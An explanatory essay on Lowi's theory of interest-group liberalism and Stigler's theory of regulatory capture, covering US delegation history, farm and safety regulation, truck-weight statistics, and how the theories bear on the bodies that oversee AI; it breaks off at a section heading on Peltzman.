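# Interest-group liberalism, broad delegation and regulatory capture in AI oversight

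## How legislatures delegate, and who oversees AI

A legislature delegates when it lets another body, usually a government agency, decide part of the law's content. Every modern democracy does this, and agencies write most of the detailed rules for medicines, banks, power stations and broadcasting. Two American theories concern who gains from delegation. The political scientist Theodore Lowi argued in 1969 that vague statutes turn law into bargaining with organised groups, which he called interest-group liberalism. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries seek and obtain regulation that serves them, which later writers have called regulatory capture. Governments are now working out how to oversee artificial intelligence, often with help from the companies that build it, so both theories have a new case to explain.

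### Statutes, agencies and rules

A statute is a law passed by a legislature. An agency is a government body that carries out statutes, such as the US Environmental Protection Agency or the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). American agencies can issue rules only if Congress grants them that power by statute, as an article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, explains. An agency that exceeds the grant acts unlawfully.

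Agencies turn that power into binding rules through rulemaking. Congress set the basic steps in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes how they work. Sometimes Congress orders a rule and sets a schedule. More often the agency surveys its own field and picks its priorities, prompted by an accident, new data, a lawsuit, or a petition from a company or an interest group. Staff talk informally with interested people before the agency publishes anything. Some agencies also hold a negotiated rulemaking, where they meet with invited interest groups to seek a consensus on the terms. If the groups agree, the agency may base its proposal on their text.

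The agency then publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, with its reasons and its legal authority. Anyone may send in a written response, called a public comment, usually within 30 to 60 days, though a complicated rule can stay open for 180 days or more. After that the agency may drop the proposal, change it, or issue a final rule. It must consider the comments, and the Office of the Federal Register lists responding to them among the duties that the 1946 act created. A White House office reviews drafts of significant rules before the agency proposes them and again before it issues the final version. Congress can cancel a final rule by passing a resolution that the president signs, and people affected by the rule can challenge it in court.

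When an agency takes public comment on a rule, it must reason from the record, meaning the comments, scientific data, expert opinions and facts it has collected. It may not choose a rule because more people wrote in favour of it than against. A single submission with good measurements can therefore count for more than ten thousand identical letters. This is a sensible way to decide a technical question, but it also favours whoever can afford to produce the measurements.

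### A number, or the public interest

How much an agency has to decide depends on what Congress wrote. For example, the Clean Air Act, as it stood in the 2010 edition of the U.S. Code, capped carbon monoxide from new cars of model year 1980 at 7.0 grams per mile, down from 15.0 grams for the three model years before. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency still had to issue the regulation but could not choose a laxer figure. An engineer with the right instrument could tell whether a car complied. A manufacturer that found the limit too strict had to ask Congress to change the law.

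Congress handled broadcasting differently. Under the U.S. Code's *Application for license* section, the FCC must determine whether granting each application will serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". The U.S. Code's *47 USC 303* uses almost the same words to govern the commission's power to classify radio stations, assign their frequencies and fix their locations. An applicant can't learn from the phrase whether local news counts for more than a strong signal, or whether a station that plays only records deserves a licence at all. The commission has to decide, and everyone with money at stake has a reason to try to influence its decisions. Statutes like these are broad delegations, meaning that they give an agency power over a subject without stating the rule it must apply.

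A single statute can combine detailed limits with broad delegation. The section of the Clean Air Act that contains the 7.0-gram limit also requires the head of the agency to set standards for any other pollutant from new vehicles that "in his judgment" contributes to dangerous air pollution. Detailed provisions can also serve special interests. Congress limited nitrogen oxides to 1.0 gram per mile from model year 1981, then allowed 2.0 grams for two years to any manufacturer that had built fewer than 300,000 cars worldwide in 1976, depended on other firms' technology and lacked the means to develop its own. Probably few companies met all three conditions. Whatever bargaining produced the exception, Congress at least wrote it into the statute, where anyone could read it.

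A number in a statute does not always limit an agency's power. Under the non-delegation doctrine, the US Constitution forbids Congress to give away its lawmaking power without a guiding standard. In *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the challengers argued that a statute letting an agency raise money must therefore contain a numerical cap or rate. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority of six, replied that a statute letting the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion would contain a number but restrain nobody. The actual statute told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for a defined set of subsidies, and Kagan read that word as both a floor and a ceiling. The majority also noted that the Court had upheld powers to regulate in the "public interest" because the rest of each statute gave the phrase some content. A statute should therefore be judged by how much of the disputed question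 the legislature settled. A number is often good evidence that it settled a lot, but the context has to support that reading.

### Why Congress leaves things open

The usual explanation for delegation is that legislators may feel they lack the technical knowledge of an agency's career staff. The Cato Institute article adds that a hierarchical agency may find it easier than a legislature to produce a coherent policy on a complicated subject. Few members of Congress know what concentration of a solvent is safe to breathe over a working life, but they can call for workers to be protected and let toxicologists set the limit.

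Speed also matters, because amending a statute is slow. A fixed number lasts well when the thing it governs stays the same. The U.S. Code (2010) limits trucks on interstate highways to 20,000 pounds on one axle. The U.S. Code's *Vehicle weight limitations* section kept that figure in a later edition, although Congress had by then changed the funding penalty printed next to it. Communications technology, by contrast, keeps changing. When Congress rewrote the telephone subsidy programme in 1996, it described the services to be covered as an "evolving level" that the FCC would redefine from time to time. As the Supreme Court stressed, Congress also told the commission what to consider each time, including whether a service was essential, affordable and widely used. The law therefore let the FCC adapt while considerably limiting its discretion. Drafting a lasting technical threshold for AI models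 is harder still, because developers now release new models within weeks of one another.

Legislatures also delegate to avoid blame. Levine, in *on government versus governance, or the rule of law versus pragmatism*, summarises Lowi's account with the example of the US Agriculture Department, which Congress expects to maintain farmers' incomes, ensure reasonable prices for consumers and serve the public interest. Those aims conflict whenever the price of wheat changes. Congress takes the credit for all of them, but the department has to disappoint somebody, and Congress can then investigate it for doing so. A legislator who delegates gives up some of the credit for the details along with the blame, so delegation is most attractive on subjects where any clear decision would make enemies.

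The motive for delegating can affect how clearly a statute states its goal. A legislature that lacks expertise or time can still set a clear goal and leave the means to the agency, but one that wants to avoid blame has a reason to leave the goal itself unclear.

Scholars disagree about whether Congress could write much more precise statutes if it tried. Pierce (2020), in *Delegation, Time, and Congressional Capacity*, argues that the modern Congress has no capacity to legislate, in which case it cannot meet a demand for precision. Bull (2025), in *The Once and Future Legislature*, examined the statutes behind the major regulations that US agencies issued in 2014 and 2018, and found that Congress had given at least reasonably detailed instructions about half the time. That figure is uncertain, because "reasonably detailed" is a matter of judgement and the study's publisher, the Pacific Legal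 Foundation, litigates against agency power and would like Congress to take policymaking back. Still, a share anywhere near half shows that Congress has at times been able to write detailed statutes. Both may be right, because agencies often issue new rules under decades-old statutes, and what Congress could write in 1970 is weak evidence of what it can write now.

### Pluralism

When Lowi published his argument, many American political scientists saw little harm in government by negotiation with organised groups. They were pluralists, who held that competition among such groups produces acceptable policy, much as competition among firms produces acceptable prices. The best-known pluralists were Robert Dahl and David Truman.

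Manley (1983), in *Neo-Pluralism*, sets out pluralism's main claims. Power in the United States is spread among many competing elites, and the people who are strong on one issue are mostly not strong on the next. Inequality exists, but it is "noncumulative": most people have some political resource, and no single resource, including money, gives its owner excessive power. A group that feels strongly enough about an issue can mobilise and get a hearing. Truman (1951) added that memberships overlap. The same person may be a Catholic, a trade unionist and a homeowner, and so will not follow any one organisation completely. In a 1967 textbook, Dahl claimed that the system tamed power and kept coercion low, won the consent of all citizens in the long run, and settled conflicts peacefully to the benefit of most of the parties.

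Levine's summary of the theory, which follows Lowi's, includes two further propositions. The first is that everyone will eventually have a group, because one will form wherever none exists. The second is that no knowable public good should override what the groups negotiate. Someone who accepts both has little reason to object to a vague mandate, since a precise statute would only end the negotiation early. On this view, an agency that consults every organised interest and compromises between them has found the public interest by the only available method.

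That portrait comes from a critic. Manley, another critic, preferred a Marxist analysis of class, but he conceded that many pluralists scrupulously recorded the system's flaws. Dahl's own views changed considerably. In 1976 he and Charles Lindblom wrote that businessmen play a different kind of role in politics from any interest group, and a much more powerful one. By 1982 Dahl's list of the defects of pluralist systems included the risk that private organisations wrongfully take over public functions, much the same complaint Lowi had made thirteen years earlier.

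In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson had already raised a serious objection to the idea that everyone ends up with a group. He pointed out that a member of a large group benefits from a campaign whether or not he contributes, and gains so little personally that he will usually leave the work to others. If a rule moves $10 million from ten million households to five companies, the companies hire lawyers because each gains $2 million, while the households don't notice losing a dollar each.

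Organised groups benefit from the effort they put into rulemaking. Levine notes that they pay people to read the Federal Register, file comments, produce evidence and testimony, and appeal against decisions they dislike. Anyone can take part, but that is little help to people who have no reason to follow the process.

### The bodies that oversee AI

American car safety follows the ordinary pattern of an agency with a mandate. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), government researchers run cars into walls, share the crash data with the public and prescribe national standards. Oversight of AI is more scattered, and much of it depends on the companies' agreement. The main bodies and instruments are these:

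- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the division of the US Commerce Department that assesses the safety of new AI models, as ABC News describes it.
- UK AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government's body for testing advanced AI models.
- The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act.
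- The European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a firm that follows one gets a presumption that it complies with EU law.
- Voluntary commitments are public promises by AI companies that no law obliges them to make or keep.
- US state laws on AI are statutes that bind companies within a state's reach unless federal law displaces them, which lawyers call preemption.
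- Federal bills are proposals before the US Congress, and they bind nobody until Congress enacts them.

CAISSI and UK AISI are AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, usually by agreement with developers and without power to compel them. Such institutes, and promises that no court will enforce, differ from the agencies Lowi had in mind, which held real legal powers under vague instructions. He described governments handing public authority to organised groups and treating the resulting bargains as the public interest. Whether these arrangements do the same has to be shown case by case.

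## Lowi's argument that vague statutes turn law into bargaining

Lowi, a liberal who taught at the University of Chicago, complained that Washington had taken on large new responsibilities and then passed the important decisions to the organised groups with most at stake. He made the case first in an article, then at length in *The End of Liberalism* (1969). A second edition in 1979 added discussion of the regulatory statutes of the 1970s. Lowi did not want to return to small government.

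*The Public Philosophy* (Lowi, 1967) starts from the growth of the federal government, which employed 2.7 civilians per thousand citizens in 1900, 7 in 1940 and 13 in 1962. From the Civil War to the Depression, Lowi wrote, almost every quarrel over a policy was also a quarrel about how much government there should be. The New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of the 1930s, settled that quarrel in favour of expansion. Politicians no longer had to defend the idea that government should act, but they still needed a principle for deciding how it should act. Lowi thought they avoided finding one by "parceling out public authority to private parties".

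### How a vague mandate becomes a privilege

The sequence begins with a statute that names a problem but gives no rule for dealing with it. Lowi's extreme case was the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933. Congress said it wanted to remove obstructions to commerce and promote cooperation among trade groups, and it let the president approve "codes of fair competition" for each industry. Lowi (2003) pointed out in *Law vs. Public Policy* that Congress itself labelled these aims a declaration of policy. The aims do not specify which kinds of competition are fair.

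A mandate like that gives officials discretion but no standard for using it. They must still decide questions such as the lowest wage a laundry may pay, and they need a reason that the losers will accept. Levine considers several possible sources for that reason. Scientists can estimate how many workers a chemical will harm, but their estimates can't determine how many injuries are acceptable. An industry's own standards are readily available, but they may be lax or shut out competitors. If officials treat each case as unique, nobody can predict the next decision. If they add up costs and benefits, they commit the government to a moral theory that many citizens reject. The remaining option is agreement among the affected groups, which Lowi thought agencies mostly relied on.

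When Congress passes a vague statute, interest groups supply the content it left out. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, trade associations drafted codes for their own industries, and a business that broke an approved code committed a crime. The Schechter brothers, who ran a poultry business in Brooklyn, were convicted under the live poultry code and appealed. In 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for them, holding that Congress had given away its lawmaking power. Lowi regarded this as the only time in the twentieth century that the Court rejected such a broad and important delegation.

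Governments have always made deals with powerful interests, but Lowi thought that American officials had stopped being ashamed of it. In his view, they had come to share the pluralists' belief that whatever the organised groups agreed on was the public interest. Logrolling, the trading of favours between politicians, had gone in his words "from necessary evil to greater good". He saw something similar in how political scientists quoted James Madison. In 1787 Madison had defined a faction as a group united by an interest "adverse to the rights of other citizens" or to the lasting interests of the community. Modern writers quoted his definition without the requirement that the group's interest harm others.

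In the last stage, the arrangement becomes hard to change. The group has a recognised place in the agency's decisions, the agency relies on the group's friends in Congress to protect its budget, and newcomers are shut out. The publisher's summary of the 2009 edition of *The End of Liberalism* describes agencies becoming captives of the groups they had set out to accommodate. *Liberalism and Juridical Democracy, or What's Interesting About Interest Group Liberalism* (1990), an assessment of the book, opens with the memoirs of David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director. Stockman had hoped to abolish subsidies to farmers and businesses, and he was dismayed at how little the Reagan administration managed to undo. But he also wanted to cut Social Security, which proved at least as hard even though its statute sets out who receives what. A programme's survival is therefore weak evidence that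 it rests on a private bargain.

Lowi called the result policy without law, meaning government action that no stated legal standard guides or limits. The economist Friedrich Hayek had warned of statutes that were merely "instructions to administrators". Lowi borrowed the phrase but rejected Hayek's suggestion that legislatures cannot enact just rules. He preferred John Locke's view that whoever holds the legislative power must govern by standing laws that the people know.

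### Bargaining over a rule and bargaining over each decision

Lowi objected to bargaining over each separate application of a rule. He did not expect to remove bargaining from politics, but he wanted people to bargain over the rule itself, in the open, before an agency applied it.

Suppose forty factories discharge cadmium into one river. If the law sets a limit of 2 milligrams per litre, the owners can lobby to raise it to 3 and may well succeed. But legislators have to vote for the weaker limit, it applies to all forty factories, and people downstream can read it. If the law requires only "adequate" protection of the river, the agency can settle with each factory separately. One owner might agree to 2 milligrams, while another threatens to close and gets 6, with three extra years to comply. Legislators don't vote on these settlements, and people downstream would have to follow forty negotiations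 to find out how clean the river will be.

In earlier work on types of policy, Lowi noticed that governments can hand out some benefits, such as river and harbour projects, by deciding each one separately, without a general rule. He doubted whether such decisions added up to a policy at all. A broad delegation allows an agency to regulate in the same way, and the regulated companies then stop having a common interest in the rule because each pursues its own settlement with the agency.

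Bargaining over a rule can also produce favours, like the Clean Air Act's nitrogen oxides exemption for a few small carmakers. Deciding case by case need not mean bargaining. Common-law judges take one dispute at a time, but they publish their reasons and have to explain any departure from them in the next case, so a rule builds up. Lowi's criticism applies to agencies that settle cases year after year without stating a principle that would bind them later.

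### From the railways to the New Deal

According to Lowi, Congress used to give more guidance when it delegated power. He started with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which set up a commission to regulate the railways. Mashaw's *Federal Administration and Administrative Law in the Gilded Age* (2010) summarises the conventional history, in which the national government began to break free of laissez-faire with this act. Foster and Warren's *From classical to progressive liberalism* also describes the first federal agencies, beginning with this commission, as attempts to constrain the power of business.

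Congress was fairly specific about what it wanted to constrain. It prohibited special rebates to favoured shippers, agreements between competing railways to pool their traffic or earnings, and charging more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction. It also required railways to publish their rates and keep their charges "reasonable and just". English and American courts had been applying similar words to carriers for generations, so the commission had earlier decisions to work from, even though the phrase sounds as open as anything Congress wrote later.

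Later statutes gave agencies less guidance. In 1914 Congress told the new Federal Trade Commission to prevent "unfair methods of competition" without listing them. The broadcasting laws required service in the public interest, a phrase with little history in that field. Lowi saw a long shift from prohibiting particular practices to announcing general goals, which went furthest in the codes of 1933.

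The contrast is real, though less sharp than Lowi's argument needed. The ban on charging more for shorter trips than for longer ones covered only traffic "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". In 1897 the Supreme Court accepted that competition between railways could make the circumstances dissimilar, and the ban lost most of its force. One loose phrase had undermined a specific rule, but the problem was easy to locate, and Congress fixed it in 1910 by deleting the phrase. It's hard to imagine a comparable fix for "the public interest", because legislators would first have to discover what the agency had taken the words to mean.

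### Farmers, the poor and the workplace

Agriculture was the best-documented of Lowi's cases. He counted ten separate systems of farm self-government, covering areas such as soil conservation, farm credit and price supports. In each, a bureau in Washington, a congressional subcommittee and local committees of farmers supported one another. Together they could usually resist pressure from the other farm programmes, the Secretary of Agriculture and even the president. Time's *Books* review of the first edition said Lowi had found that blocs of farmers really determined the Agriculture Department's policies. It added that timber interests had similar sway over the Interior Department, and local developers over the Army Corps of Engineers.

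People who approved of the farm programme described it in much the same way. Donald Blaisdell wrote in 1940 that farmers and their representatives had become working parts of its mechanism, and he thought few laws went further in providing for "economic self-government". But only some of the people affected got to govern themselves. In the cotton South of the 1930s, landowners dominated the local committees, and many of them evicted tenants and sharecroppers from land that the government was paying them to leave unplanted. Shoppers paid more for food and had no committee to represent them.

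Lowi's second case, from his own side of politics, was the Economic Opportunity Act of 1964, the main statute of Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty. The Act funded community action programmes, which were to have the "maximum feasible participation" of the people they served. Congress wrote much less about what a programme had to provide or how to judge whether it had worked. The officials in charge wanted local government, churches, charities, business, labour and the poor all to help run the programmes. Lowi wrote that, to an interest-group liberal, poverty was becoming "just another status around which power centers ought to organize".

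He compared this unfavourably with the Social Security Act of 1935, which offered aid to defined categories of people, including the old, the blind and dependent children. If a state office refused someone aid, they could point to the category and demand a hearing, whereas a poor family whose local programme had spent its grant badly could only try to get a friend onto the board. This is probably Lowi's strongest comparison, since both statutes had generous aims and much the same supporters, and differed mainly in whether they gave a person a benefit to claim.

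In the second edition Lowi extended the argument to safety regulation. Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970 and defined a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". A foundry owner and a trade union could both accept that definition and still disagree about what it required for a particular machine. To get the agency started, Congress told it to adopt existing national consensus standards during its first two years, without ordinary rulemaking. Private bodies had written most of these as voluntary guidance, with a great deal of help from company engineers, and OSHA made them binding. Levine cites Lowi's discussion of the agency as an example of interest-group liberals giving legal force to agreements among stakeholders.

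Two years later Congress set up the Consumer Product Safety Commission to protect the public from "unreasonable" risks of injury. The act required the commission to invite outside organisations to offer to draft each new standard. This made sense because a company that makes lawnmowers knows more about blades and guards than a new government office does, and a standard that ignores manufacturing can be useless. But the organisations best able to accept were those with engineers on staff, and most of those engineers worked for manufacturers or their trade associations.

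### Lowi's charges against the system

Lowi's first charge was that interest-group liberalism corrupts democratic control. Reviewing the argument two decades later, the political scientist James Q. Wilson quoted Lowi's phrase for the damage, "the atrophy of institutions of popular control". *Juridical Democracy versus American Democracy* (Wilson, 1990) explained that administrators' relations with groups determine how they use their discretion, and that popular choice has little influence. Voters can remove a senator who supported a bad rule but not the officers of a trade association, and few citizens have time to work out which of several hundred agency proceedings produced the decision they dislike. Time reported that Lowi found the result uncomfortably like Mussolini's corporate state. That comparison goes too far, because an American who objected to the farm committees could form a rival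 organisation, publish attacks on them and vote for a congressman who promised to abolish them.

Lowi also argued that such a government cannot plan. If every programme belongs to its own constituency, nobody has the authority to weigh one against another. For years the federal government paid some farmers to take land out of production while it built dams to irrigate new farmland in the West. Each programme made sense to the people involved in it. Kirkus Reviews (1969) thought Lowi most convincing on this subject, and quoted his verdict that agencies had become "loose, not flexible, static, not stable". The charge is plausible, but Congress has also passed contradictory statutes in clear language, so vagueness can only be part of the explanation.

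The charge that the system cannot do justice assumes that justice means officials treating like cases alike under a rule they could state. Without a rule, a person who gets a bad outcome cannot show that it was wrong. Lowi's evidence came largely from housing. Liberals had supported urban renewal to revive cities, but according to Time's account of the book, developers and inadequate local authorities took control of it. They used public money to demolish the homes of black families and push the residents into ghettos. Real estate interests also came to control the Federal Housing Administration.

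These were grave injustices, and loose federal standards made them easier to commit, but clear rules would not necessarily have prevented them. In the 1930s the Federal Housing Administration wrote its preference for racially segregated neighbourhoods into a manual. The Social Security Act, which Lowi admired, explicitly excluded farm and domestic workers from old-age insurance, which shut out most black workers in the South. A clearly stated rule can still be unfair, but it gives the people it harms something definite to challenge in court or at an election.

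Lowi's last charge was that informal dealing replaces legal form. He returned to it in *Law vs. Public Policy*, first given as a lecture in 2002, where he tried to explain why Americans had come to prefer the word "policy" to the word "law". He thought "policy" sounded softer and less permanent, and let people hope to take part at every stage. Lowi told a story, which he called apocryphal, about a lobbyist whose bill President Grover Cleveland refused to support because it was unconstitutional. The lobbyist asked, "What's the Constitution between friends?" Such informality benefits people who are already friends of the president. Lowi quoted Alexis de Tocqueville's observation that the chief merit of forms is to serve as a barrier between the strong and the weak. He accepted that formal rules and real practice differ somewhat in every institution, including families and sports, but in a democratic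 government he took the size of that gap as a measure of illegitimacy.

### Objections to the diagnosis

Jean Tournon, a political scientist at Grenoble and an early critic of Lowi, thought Lowi had attacked the wrong people. He gave his article a subtitle that translates roughly as "a botched killing", meaning that the group theory of politics, which Arthur Bentley founded in 1908 and David Truman developed in 1951, had survived Lowi's attack. In *Le pluralisme*, Tournon (1971) argued that the ideology Lowi described glorifies organised groups while ignoring the unorganised, assumes that the groups' claims naturally harmonise, and appeals to the public interest. He thought group theory had very little in common with this ideology.

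Tournon has a good case on the texts. Truman gave considerable weight to interests that had not yet organised but might do so if others ignored them. The 1967 article, which is about the errors of pluralists, makes a bad mistake of its own in a footnote. The footnote says many group theorists believe that the interaction of groups will serve a "totally inclusive interest", and it cites two pages of Truman on which he wrote that no such interest exists.

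Lowi may have been wrong about where the philosophy came from and still right about how agencies behaved, because his main target was what people in government believed. Officials in the 1960s were more likely to have read the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who held that the power of large firms tends to produce a "countervailing power" among their workers, suppliers or customers. Where it did not appear, Galbraith wanted the government to help create it. Lowi pointed out that this turned a theory about society into a programme for government.

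Tournon also objected that the New Deal only followed an old American pattern in sharing out power among minorities. The objection has some merit, since the nineteenth-century tariff also served particular interests. Lowi could reply that the scale had changed, because by his own figures the civil service was almost five times larger relative to the population in 1962 than in 1900. He could also reply that earlier politicians had not treated sharing out power as a principle, but this is hard to test, since there is no reliable measure of how sincerely they held their views.

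A more sympathetic defence of the New Deal is that it organised people who had been weak. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protected workers who wanted to join a union, and union membership grew sharply over the next ten years. If policy comes from bargaining among groups, then helping the weak to form groups seems reasonable for a liberal government. The War on Poverty tried to do the same for the poor.

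Lowi's answer was that each newly recognised group becomes another privileged one, whose leaders may not represent its members well, while people outside it are no better off than before. That is too harsh on the unions, which won real gains for millions of workers who had previously had to accept what they were offered. But the labour act also supports his wider argument in a way its defenders tend to overlook, because Congress stated the workers' rights and listed five practices that employers had to stop, such as sacking people for union activity. The act therefore gave workers rules they could enforce as well as representation, while community action offered the poor mainly representation.

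The most serious difficulty for Lowi's argument is that agencies and courts enforced some vague statutes hard against industry. By the 1960s many progressives had concluded that agencies were under the influence of the businesses they regulated, and turned to the courts for help. Law & Liberty's *Should the Courts Tame Our Administrative State?* describes judges of that period using their review of agencies to expand regulation, especially on the environment and civil rights. This should not have happened if broad language always gave the best-organised industry control of policy.

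OSHA itself has used its discretion against powerful companies. In 1978, under the same loose definition that Lowi criticised, it cut the permitted concentration of benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. The oil industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck the limit down because the agency had not first found a significant risk at the old level. The next year the Court upheld a costly limit on cotton dust that the textile industry had fought. In both cases the agency set a numerical limit that applied to every employer covered.

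Part of this fits Lowi's account. He argued that organised groups fill the gap in a vague statute, and trade unions are organised groups. Unlike Stigler's theory of how industries obtain the regulation they want, his does not require industry to win. But a theory that fits both lax and strict enforcement risks fitting any outcome. The benzene limit is harder for Lowi to explain, because the agency turned an open mandate into a general rule by itself, against the wishes of the best-funded party. He knew this was possible, since his remedy, which he called juridical democracy, asks agencies to do it when Congress has failed to. This suggests that a broad delegation makes private bargaining likely, and that how likely depends on who else has organised and whether courts scrutinise the agency.

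The American Interest's *the dead end of more democracy* (2019) calls Lowi's criticisms fundamentally valid but argues that the American system is now more open and accessible than ever. Environmental and consumer organisations now take part in proceedings that trade associations once had nearly to themselves. Their participation does more to answer the complaint that the process was closed than the complaint that statutes lack clear rules. People with a small stake in a decision still have little reason to organise, as Olson showed, and negotiations with more participants are harder for them to follow.

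### Four questions for any delegation

Lowi's argument holds up best against these objections when used to examine particular arrangements, because a vague statute can lead to either a poultry code or a benzene limit. Four questions distinguish these kinds of outcome, for AI as well as for railways.

1. **Does a law state a rule?** It does if an outsider with the relevant facts could use the text to tell whether a company had complied. A limit of 7.0 grams of carbon monoxide per mile passes easily. A duty to test AI models for dangerous capabilities does not, unless someone also settles which tests count and which results should stop a release. Many statutes fall in between, giving an agency a defined goal and a list of things to consider.

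2. **If not, who supplies one?** An agency may write a rule after public comment, or adopt a text from a private standards body. A company may write its own. Sometimes nobody does, and officials settle each case as it comes, which is the situation Lowi thought most open to abuse.

3. **Who is absent from the bargain?** Tenants were missing from the cotton committees, and shoppers from all ten of the farm systems. An attendance list is only a start, because a small charity with one seat and no engineers may be unable to dispute a technical claim. It helps to ask who will pay if the agreed terms turn out to be too weak.

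4. **Can anyone compel or review the result?** Compelling means making the company do what the terms require, through an inspector, a fine or a court order. Reviewing means making the people who set the terms justify them to someone who can overturn them. The poultry code had plenty of compulsion, as the Schechters discovered, and they escaped it only because a court could review it. A purely voluntary arrangement may have neither, in which case the company can change the terms whenever they become inconvenient.

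## Stigler's theory of how industries obtain the regulation they want

Stigler started from the businesses that a law affects, whereas Lowi's four questions start from the law's wording. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler described a kind of market in which industries want to use the state's power to coerce, and politicians can supply it in exchange for political support. He concluded that industries as a rule acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

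Most economists then assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures, such as a monopoly that overcharges. By the 1960s, evidence had begun to cast doubt on this assumption. According to Brookings' *Summary of the Papers* (1989), regulation raised prices in trucking, where many small firms already competed, and failed to hold them down in public utilities, where customers had no other supplier.

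Stigler called such regulation "acquired". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. The phrase now usually means that an industry steadily steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests.

### What an industry wants from the state

The most obvious thing an industry can ask the government for is money. US domestic airlines had received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies by 1968, whether or not they carried any mail. But a cash subsidy attracts new companies that want a share. Stigler used this to explain why oil refiners preferred import quotas to cash. The quotas cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if it had not had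 to share the money with every new refinery.

For the same reason, Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since Congress created it in 1938. Interstate trucking firms needed a certificate from the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). The number of carriers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to 16,000 in 1967, even though the freight they hauled grew enormously and thousands of truckers applied for certificates every year.

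Industries also ask the state to hold back substitutes for their product and to encourage goods that are used with it. Butter producers want the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread production, and airlines lobby for subsidies to airports. Finally, an industry may want officials to fix prices, because a cartel with many members can't easily stop them from undercutting one another. For example, a legal ban on paying interest on current accounts spared American banks from competing for those deposits.

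In Stigler's theory, regulation also has costs, which an industry weighs before asking for it. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so when the government first handed out the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 per cent of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Official reviews cause delay, which according to one study added 5 or 6 per cent to the price of natural gas sold across state lines. Outsiders also gain influence over the industry's decisions, so railways have to keep running trains on lines that lose money.

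### What it pays, and why the losers put up with it

A political party needs votes and resources, and an industry that wants regulation has to provide both. Resources include campaign contributions, a businessman's time as head of a fundraising committee, and jobs for party workers. Stigler also theorized that so many politicians are lawyers because everyone needs a lawyer. A company can reward a congressman who is a lawyer by hiring his firm, but it would have to bribe one who is a doctor.

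The public loses more from such regulation than the industry gains, and the public has more votes. Stigler thought the industry prevails anyway because opposing the regulation takes too much effort for an individual voter. Five billion dollars a year came to about $25 per American. To save that $25, a voter had to learn that the quotas existed, work out how they affected the price of petrol, and find a candidate who opposed them and was tolerable on everything else. An election settles hundreds of questions at once, so a mild preference on any one of them has almost no effect.

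Even voters who know what is happening have to organise, and Olson had shown that members of a large group seldom do. ProMarket (2021), the online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, notes that Stigler drew on Olson in concluding that a compact group of producers will organise more successfully. A congressman who refuses favours to ten large industries therefore makes ten determined enemies. He can't make up for their opposition by winning the votes of people who dislike oil quotas, farm subsidies or unnecessary navy shipyards, because few people dislike any of these enough to vote on it.

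The argument also implies that an industry will struggle to get the regulation it wants when the people it would hurt are few, rich and alert. Stigler tried to test both parts of the argument with data from the American states.

### Truck weights and barbers' licences

By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. Stigler expected each state's limit to reflect three interests. Farmers who owned trucks would want heavy ones allowed. Railways would object less where their average haul was long, since trucks could not yet compete over such distances. The public would accept heavier trucks where the roads could bear them.

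He fitted an equation to the limits for four-wheel trucks in 48 states, measured in thousands of pounds:

limit = 12.28 + 0.0336 × (trucks on farms per 1,000 farm workers) + 0.0287 × (average rail haul in miles) + 0.2641 × (percentage of state highways with a high-quality surface)

All three factors had statistically significant effects in the direction he expected, and together they accounted for half of the variation between states. Kentucky had 20 farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers and good surfaces on under 2 per cent of its highways. The equation predicts a limit of about 20,000 pounds there, and the actual limit was 18,000. New York had 220 farm trucks per 1,000 farm workers and good surfaces on 21.5 per cent of its highways. Its predicted limit is about 30,000 pounds, and the actual limit was 33,600.

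The equation for six-wheel trucks fitted less well, accounting for only 24 per cent of the variation. The effect of road quality was not statistically significant (t = 1.15, where about 2 is the usual minimum), although Stigler describes all three factors as significant in the text.

These results suggest that economic interests shaped the limits, but not that any one industry dictated them. Farmers' interests conflicted with the railways', and the public's interest in its roads also mattered. An honest official trying to balance transport costs against road damage might have produced a similar pattern. The limits in Texas and Louisiana, which Stigler also describes, are harder to explain that way, because they depended on how many railway stations a truck served, which makes no difference to the damage it does to a road. A truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one station, but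 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

His test on occupational licensing gave even weaker results. A licence keeps out competitors because practising without one is a crime. Stigler took eleven occupations, from barbers to veterinarians, and recorded when each state first licensed them. He expected licensing to come earlier where an occupation was larger, and so had more votes, and where more of its members lived in big cities and could organise more easily. Nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all with the expected sign. Many of the other thirteen had the wrong sign. When he pooled the occupations, city living still mattered but size did not. Stigler called the results "not robust" and partly blamed crude data. For instance, he used 1930 data on barbers, although 14 states had licensed them since before 1910.

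Stigler also compared whole occupations, ten licensed and seven unlicensed, using figures for 1960. Members of the licensed occupations earned an average of $8,741, against $5,768 for the unlicensed ones, and were much less likely to work for an employer. The difference in employment fits the theory well, since employers would have a reason to fight licensing. The earnings gap is harder to interpret, because restricting entry is supposed to raise earnings and Stigler could only assume that the gap existed before licensing.

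### Peltzman's regulator serves more than one master

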